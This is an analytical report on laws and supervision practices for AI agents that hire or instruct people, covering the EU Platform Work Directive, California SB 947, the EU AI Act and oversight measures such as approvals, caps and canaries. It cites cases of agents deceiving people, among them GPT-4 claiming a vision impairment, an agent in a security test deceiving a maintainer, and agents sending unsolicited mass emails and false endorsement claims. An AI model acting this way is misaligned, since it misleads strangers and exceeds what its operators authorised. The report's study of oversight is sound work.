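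The main new law in Europe is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It gives people who work through digital labour platforms several rights:

- The law presumes that the platform employs them if the facts indicate direction and control, and the platform has to prove otherwise.
- A human being must take any decision to suspend or close their account.
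- They can demand an explanation of decisions that an automated system took or supported. If the decision is to refuse payment, the platform must give its reasons in writing.
- They can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

The Directive is enacted, but member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on EUobserver. As of late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country puts it into national law.

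Even where the EU Platform Work Directive is in force, it may not cover a marketplace where agents hire people. It applies to digital labour platforms, which it defines as services that organise paid work and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Lawyers at Littler, in Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, expect this definition to reach websites for freelancers, but the Directive's preamble excludes sites that merely display offers and requests. A marketplace that matches workers with jobs and handles their payment does more than that, though it could argue that its customers make the automated decisions.

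The presumption of employment has a similar weakness, because it concerns only the relationship between the worker and the platform, while on these marketplaces the customer's agent gives the instructions. If the agent found the worker by email and paid him directly, there would be no platform and the Directive would not apply.

Injured workers face two more gaps in protection. The Directive's specific safety duties, such as assessing the risk of accidents, protect only people with an employment relationship. The presumption of employment also does not apply to social security proceedings unless a country chooses to extend it, so a worker could win employee status in a case against the platform and still have to argue separately for accident benefits.

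### California's law on dismissal by software

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower protection into law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result from other evidence or the underlying data. The employer must also tell the employee in writing and name a human contact. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, and the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law.

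The law does not define "primarily", and The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that litigation will test this gap. The dismissal at Andon Market in San Francisco, which came before the law takes effect, shows why the word matters. The agent recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs asked it to reconsider, and they then approved the recommendation. They could probably have corroborated it from the record of late arrivals. But people who have pressed the software for a different answer are a weak check on that answer, and the law does not require an independent reviewer.

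The law would not protect someone hired as a contractor for one errand. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have covered independent contractors and decisions on hiring and job assignments, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Under the enacted law, an agent can still choose the workers and write their instructions without human review.

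### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, delayed some of its rules, but two of the three that matter most for agents that instruct people already apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives these dates:

| Rule | Applies from | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 | AI systems in general |
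| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Providers of systems that interact directly with people |
| High-risk rules for recruitment and workforce management | 2 December 2027 | Systems intended for those uses |

The ban on manipulation covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could apply to an agent that invented an emergency to get someone into a dangerous building. It probably would not apply to the loudspeaker agent, because that agent's false claim of ownership was a mistake.

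The disclosure duty applies to systems in every risk category. According to Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026), providers must design their systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A marketplace that advertises AI employers might rely on that exception. Even if the exception did not apply, the worker would not have learned from the notice who owned the loudspeakers.

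The high-risk rules require human oversight, but whether they apply to a system depends on its intended use. They would cover a product sold for managing staff, but might not cover a general assistant that hires somebody without being told to, since nobody intended it for recruitment. The rules also do not apply to systems already on the market by 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

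Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act suits systems whose limits and risks stay fairly stable after release. They conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, and that its oversight rules are a poor fit for software meant to work largely without people. This is a scholarly assessment, not a ruling on what the Act requires. It is most convincing for the high-risk rules, because the ban on manipulation and the disclosure duty do not depend on whether a system is classed as high-risk.

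Gardhouse and colleagues also describe the problem of many hands, in which several companies share the work of building and running an agent and none has all the information about it. The Act tries to solve this by making providers pass on information, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider this inadequate. In the loudspeaker case, the developer could have warned that its model misreads records, but only the hire company could have checked the invoice. The Act's fines would not compensate the neighbour, so she would still have to bring her claim under national law.

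## Supervising an agent that gives people instructions

A supervisor has a chance to prevent harm, whereas courts and regulators mostly deal with it afterward. Much of the practice of supervising agents comes from programming, where an agent writes code and a person checks it. The programmer can run the code on a test machine first and restore the previous version if something breaks.

An instruction to a person can be hard to take back. Deleting a message does not make the recipient forget it, and they may act on it within minutes. The fastest round of the Stanford coin-flip experiments collected all its data in 25 minutes.

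The supervisor also sees the agent's log but not the person's situation. The chat between GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker contains every message but does not show whether the worker believed the model's lie. The log of a delivery job would not show that the courier was ill or the stairs were icy unless the courier mentioned it.

### Limits before the first message

With fixed wording, people write and approve a text once, and the agent may only copy it. This would have kept false promises out of the questionnaires that agents drafted in the AI Village. Once the text exists, copying it takes almost no time and leaves less to review. Across the nine Stanford experiments, Prystawski and colleagues count 262 different pairs of sequences among the 288 shown, but only the sequences were supposed to change.

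Fixed wording fails when someone asks a question it doesn't answer. An agent that writes its own reply can invent something, as GPT-4 did when it claimed to have a vision impairment. Correct instructions can also be sent to the wrong person. If the template contains a mistake, such as the merge error in the Stanford prompt, every participant may receive it.

A bounded design space limits what the agent can choose. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, the checking program required every expert's stated accuracy to lie between 50% and 100%, and rejected designs in which all the experts were equally accurate. Outside research, a list of approved websites, people and kinds of job serves the same purpose. Such a list would have kept the agent in the British security test away from the software maintainer it tried to deceive.

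These automatic checks take almost no time, but they limit what the agent can discover. In *Automating the practice of science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out that automated methods search a predefined range of experiments, while new lines of research often need a completely new kind of experiment. The checks also don't prevent bad choices within the permitted range. For example, ordering food was part of Mona's job at the Stockholm café, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

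Approval before first contact means a person reads the agent's message and recipient list before anything goes out. A reviewer willing to refuse would have stopped the Village's unsolicited emails to programmers, charities and journalists. The delay depends mainly on whether the reviewer is available. Checking 32 pairs of coin sequences at ten seconds each takes about five minutes, but if the reviewer has gone home for the night, the wait is longer than it took to collect the data for all nine Stanford rounds. Large batches also add to the delay, since reading 300 emails at a minute each would take five hours.

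Approving an agent's first message does not control the later ones. The agent that offered the Wired reporter a flower delivery sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Oversight also depends on the reviewer's judgment. The Zurich researchers said they had read every AI-written comment before posting it on Reddit, yet they posted comments that used invented identities.

Limits on spending and the number of messages are easy to enforce outside the agent, through a prepaid account or a cap on outgoing messages. They would have cut the Village's email campaigns short, and they cause no delay until the agent reaches them.

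A cap also makes it harder for an agent to keep asking until someone agrees. In the earlier example of a dubious errand, asking five people instead of 50 lowers the agent's chance of finding someone who agrees from 92% to 23%, but it also lowers the chance that at least one person reports the errand from 64% to 10%. A cap does not prevent harm from a single cheap errand.

Researchers can also involve fewer people by using a model trained to imitate human behaviour. The AutoCog paper suggests running the first searches on such a model and recruiting people only to test the theories that survive. How well this works depends on how closely the model's behaviour matches people's in the task being studied.

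### Measures for people who already have instructions

A named human contact gives people someone to tell when an instruction looks wrong. A person who read Heifer International's refusals could have stopped the Village's agents from claiming that the charity endorsed their benefits tool. The agent does not have to wait for the contact, so having one only takes up staff time.

The contact needs the power to pause the agent, or they will only be able to apologize when someone complains. Separate software should give people the contact's name, because an agent that writes under a false identity is unlikely to include it. Many people will still not complain because, like participants in the persuasion trials, they cannot tell when a claim is false.

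Stopping the agent is not enough if people are already carrying out its instructions. AISI stopped its security test within about an hour of noticing a problem, but stopping the test could not remove what the agents had already posted online.

Suppose 40 people start a three-and-a-half-minute task at even intervals over 25 minutes, and a supervisor discovers after ten minutes that the material is harmful. About ten people have finished, six are partway through and 24 have not started. Closing recruitment protects the 24 who have not started. To help the six who are partway through, the supervisor's command must also interrupt open sessions. The ten who have finished need a follow-up message.

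For errands, the operator needs a list of everyone the agent has instructed and a way to reach them that doesn't go through the agent. The operator should also promise to pay for cancelled work, since otherwise a worker who is nearly done has a reason to ignore a message to stop. These measures don't slow the agent down in normal use. They might not have prevented any of the documented failures, but they could have corrected some, such as the emails about the charity's supposed endorsement.

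Logs and other records help afterwards, as when the Stanford team inspected the agent's code and found that the merge error had done no damage. A review can prevent a repeat only if someone acts on what it finds. The Village's organisers already had evidence of mass emailing when they set the goal that led to more of it.

| Measure | Documented failure it could have prevented | Cost in speed | What it misses |
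|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | False promises in the AI Village's drafts | Almost none once people have approved the text | Replies to questions; a correct text sent to the wrong person |
| Bounded design space | The British test agent's approach to an outside maintainer | Almost none, but new kinds of task have to wait for people | Bad choices within the limits |
| Approval before first contact | The Village's unsolicited emails | Minutes to hours, or overnight | Later messages; errors that the reviewer overlooks |
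| Limits on spending and numbers | Most of the Village's mass email | None until the agent reaches the limit | Harm from one cheap errand |
| Named human contact | The false claim that a charity had endorsed a tool | None for the agent; staff time | People who notice nothing or don't complain |
| Stop command that reaches people | None outright; it could have limited the spread of false claims | None until someone uses it | People who have already acted |
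| Logs reviewed afterwards | The Village's second wave of mass email | None for the agent; hours of reading | The first incident; anything that happens off screen |

Software can enforce the limits on wording, choices and numbers, but the other measures depend on a person paying attention. Those measures matter most for an agent with an open-ended goal, because its operator can't list every acceptable message in advance.

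### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

People who supervise agents a lot may lose the abilities that supervision requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that developers make this worse by designing agents around their performance instead of the supervisor's needs.

Mitchell and colleagues argue in part that when agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, users start approving without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. They also argue that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

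In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link sustained AI use to fading skills and less critical thinking, as well as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

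The evidence for wandering attention is stronger than the evidence for lasting damage. A brain measurement taken while someone writes an essay with help is weak evidence of whether that person could later spot a dangerous instruction. Some of the other evidence is developers' own accounts of how tedious their work has become. Most of the examples come from coding, writing and older kinds of automation, not from agents that direct people.

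The attention problem could well be worse with agents that give people instructions. A tired code reviewer can at least run tests, but a supervisor has no test for whether a stranger will find a message threatening.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop that would make the problem worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, and the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour smooth summaries that are easy to approve. This risk is plausible, but they have not measured it.

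They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is convincing for an agent that contacts people, because the recipient may act before the supervisor can check the instruction again. Supervisors may still improve with practice, and only studies over time could settle whether they do.

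### Ways to keep a supervisor alert

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposals into six groups, some for developers and others for the organisations that use agents:

- **Strategic friction:** the supervisor has to think before approving, for instance by recording a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- **Decision design:** the agent asks for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, presents related actions together, and leaves mechanical checks to software.
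- **Behavioural monitoring:** the organisation watches for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- **Training and exercises:** supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Workload and scheduling:** supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts.
- **Role design:** supervisors have the relevant expertise and do not benefit from approving.

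Staff at Andon Labs would have handled the dismissal at Andon Market better if they had read the attendance record and written down what they thought was fair before asking Luna, the shop's AI manager, for its recommendation. They would then have had an independent opinion to compare with Luna's.

Another proposal is to plant known errors, called canaries, and see whether the supervisor catches them. If a supervisor overlooks one error in five, planting ten gives an 89% chance of revealing at least one lapse. When the agent writes to people, the planted messages must go into a queue that cannot send them. Otherwise, a real participant would receive any planted error the supervisor missed, such as a false promise.

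Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors has drawbacks. It is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance. Supervisors who know that short reviews look bad might simply leave the window open longer. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposals together, and they call for research to do so.

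Their list includes limiting what an agent may do alone and leaving routine checks to software. Both save the supervisor's attention for the messages that need it, so following the list does not mean adding more approvals.

### What developers' guidance leaves to the user

Developers currently leave much of the supervision to users. Chatbot companies warn that their software can make mistakes and recommend checking important information. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Anthropic's guidance on agents emphasises giving instructions at the start and having the agent return to the user when it needs to. They add that Salesforce and Amazon Web Services describe roles for people but not how people behave during long sessions.

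Operators who let an agent decide when to consult them are relying on it to ask before contacting strangers. The Village's agents emailed strangers without being told to, so relying on an agent to ask would be unwise. Operators can instead require approval for every new recipient and enforce that rule outside the agent.

Warnings to users also do not reach the people an agent instructs. A worker who takes a job from a marketplace listing never sees the chat window where the operator is warned that the software may be wrong.

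### What workplace risk scenarios can show

Incident reports poorly capture slow changes such as a supervisor's fading attention. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate such problems using a language model. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of jobs, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to generate up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm for each task.

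The model was prompted to consider the technology, people's interaction with it, and wider effects on organisations and society. It produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by severity and by whether the agent assisted or replaced a worker.

The researchers then recruited 45 workers from ten occupations. They drew ten scenarios at random for each occupation, and each worker rated the ten for their own job on a scale from 1 to 5. The 450 ratings covered only about 100 different scenarios, or 1.2% of the collection. The average rating was 4.03 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. A second language model rated the whole collection and gave it 4.81 for plausibility.

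| Kind of risk | Scenarios | Share of all scenarios | Share in which the agent assists a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads a situation, gives wrong advice or acts wrongly | 2,558 | 30.6% | 69% |
| Workers lose skills or stop checking the agent | 1,782 | 21.3% | 97% |
| Operations fail | 744 | 8.9% | 17% |
| Agent manipulates people | 8 | 0.1% | 38% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that keeping a worker involved does not make an agent safe, because the worker may stop questioning it. In 1,420 of their scenarios, or 17% of the total, workers stop checking or judging the agent's output. This matches what Mitchell and colleagues fear, but it is not independent evidence. The scenarios came from a language model, which learns from text that includes decades of warnings about automation, and the researchers' prompt included a framework that listed over-reliance as a risk.

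A high plausibility rating shows that someone who does the job can imagine the event happening, but it does not measure how often the event happens, because people can find a vivid but rare accident plausible. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the shares describe their collection, not real workplaces.

The warning matters for manipulation, which has only eight scenarios even though false claims to outsiders recur in the case reports of agents that contacted people. The method starts from the tasks of workers who use agents, so it is likely to miss what an agent might do to people outside the organisation. An organisation could still use the scenarios as a checklist for planning supervision if it adds scenarios that involve outsiders.

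### The case for lighter supervision

Supervision takes time and can distort research. Musslick and colleagues write that automation can produce discoveries faster and with fewer resources. It can also reduce human error and experimenter bias, in which a researcher's expectations unconsciously influence a study. They report that automated data collection in animal research led researchers to refute earlier results, including evidence that newborn chicks can learn statistical patterns.

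When the procedure is harmless, there are good reasons to let software run individual sessions without human intervention. Software can give the fortieth participant exactly the same instructions as the first. A supervisor who sees interim results might also be tempted to pause a round that is going badly for a favourite theory. Showing the supervisor complaints and dropout rates, but not which theory the results favour, would reduce that temptation.

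Automated systems can also keep fuller records than people do. AutoCog's logs, for example, include the reasons for dropping a theory, which a human researcher might never write down. But these records are complete only for the software's side of the experiment. They include a participant's answers but not whether the participant was upset for the rest of the day.

Musslick and colleagues see grounds for always keeping people involved in judging whether research serves human needs, because those needs change. They also cite simulations in which choosing experiments at random worked better than an automated method guided by theory. A fast system with a wrong assumption may put more people through uninformative experiments.

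In *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming* (Nature, 2026), Lisa Messeri and MJ Crockett argue that young scientists learn to judge whether data look reasonable and whether a result fits with earlier research by doing hands-on, entry-level work. If AI takes over that work, trainees may never learn enough to supervise the AI. In experiments on people, entry-level work includes sitting with participants and answering their questions, which is also how a researcher learns to recognise confusion or distress.

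Automation benefits a laboratory immediately, but a loss of expertise would take years to show, so it could go unnoticed. Messeri and Crockett present this loss as a danger, not an established result. A laboratory can guard against it fairly easily by having software run the routine rounds and trainees run some sessions themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend much the same for supervisors.

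Light supervision is appropriate for the coin-flip experiments because their wording is fixed and their material is harmless. An agent that hires strangers for errands has neither safeguard. Its speed and consistency help less if it sends people to the wrong address.

At the end of their article on AUTO-PSYCH, Prystawski and colleagues discuss three risks of automated science: scientific theories could become too alike, a flood of papers could overwhelm reviewers, and scientists could lose the skills to judge the results. These are all risks to science and scientists, and the discussion does not mention risks to participants. That omission is understandable for a task with coin flips, but Prystawski and colleagues also expect their approach to work for other kinds of experiment. A laboratory that adapted it to study grief or fear would have to treat harm to participants as the most important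 risk.
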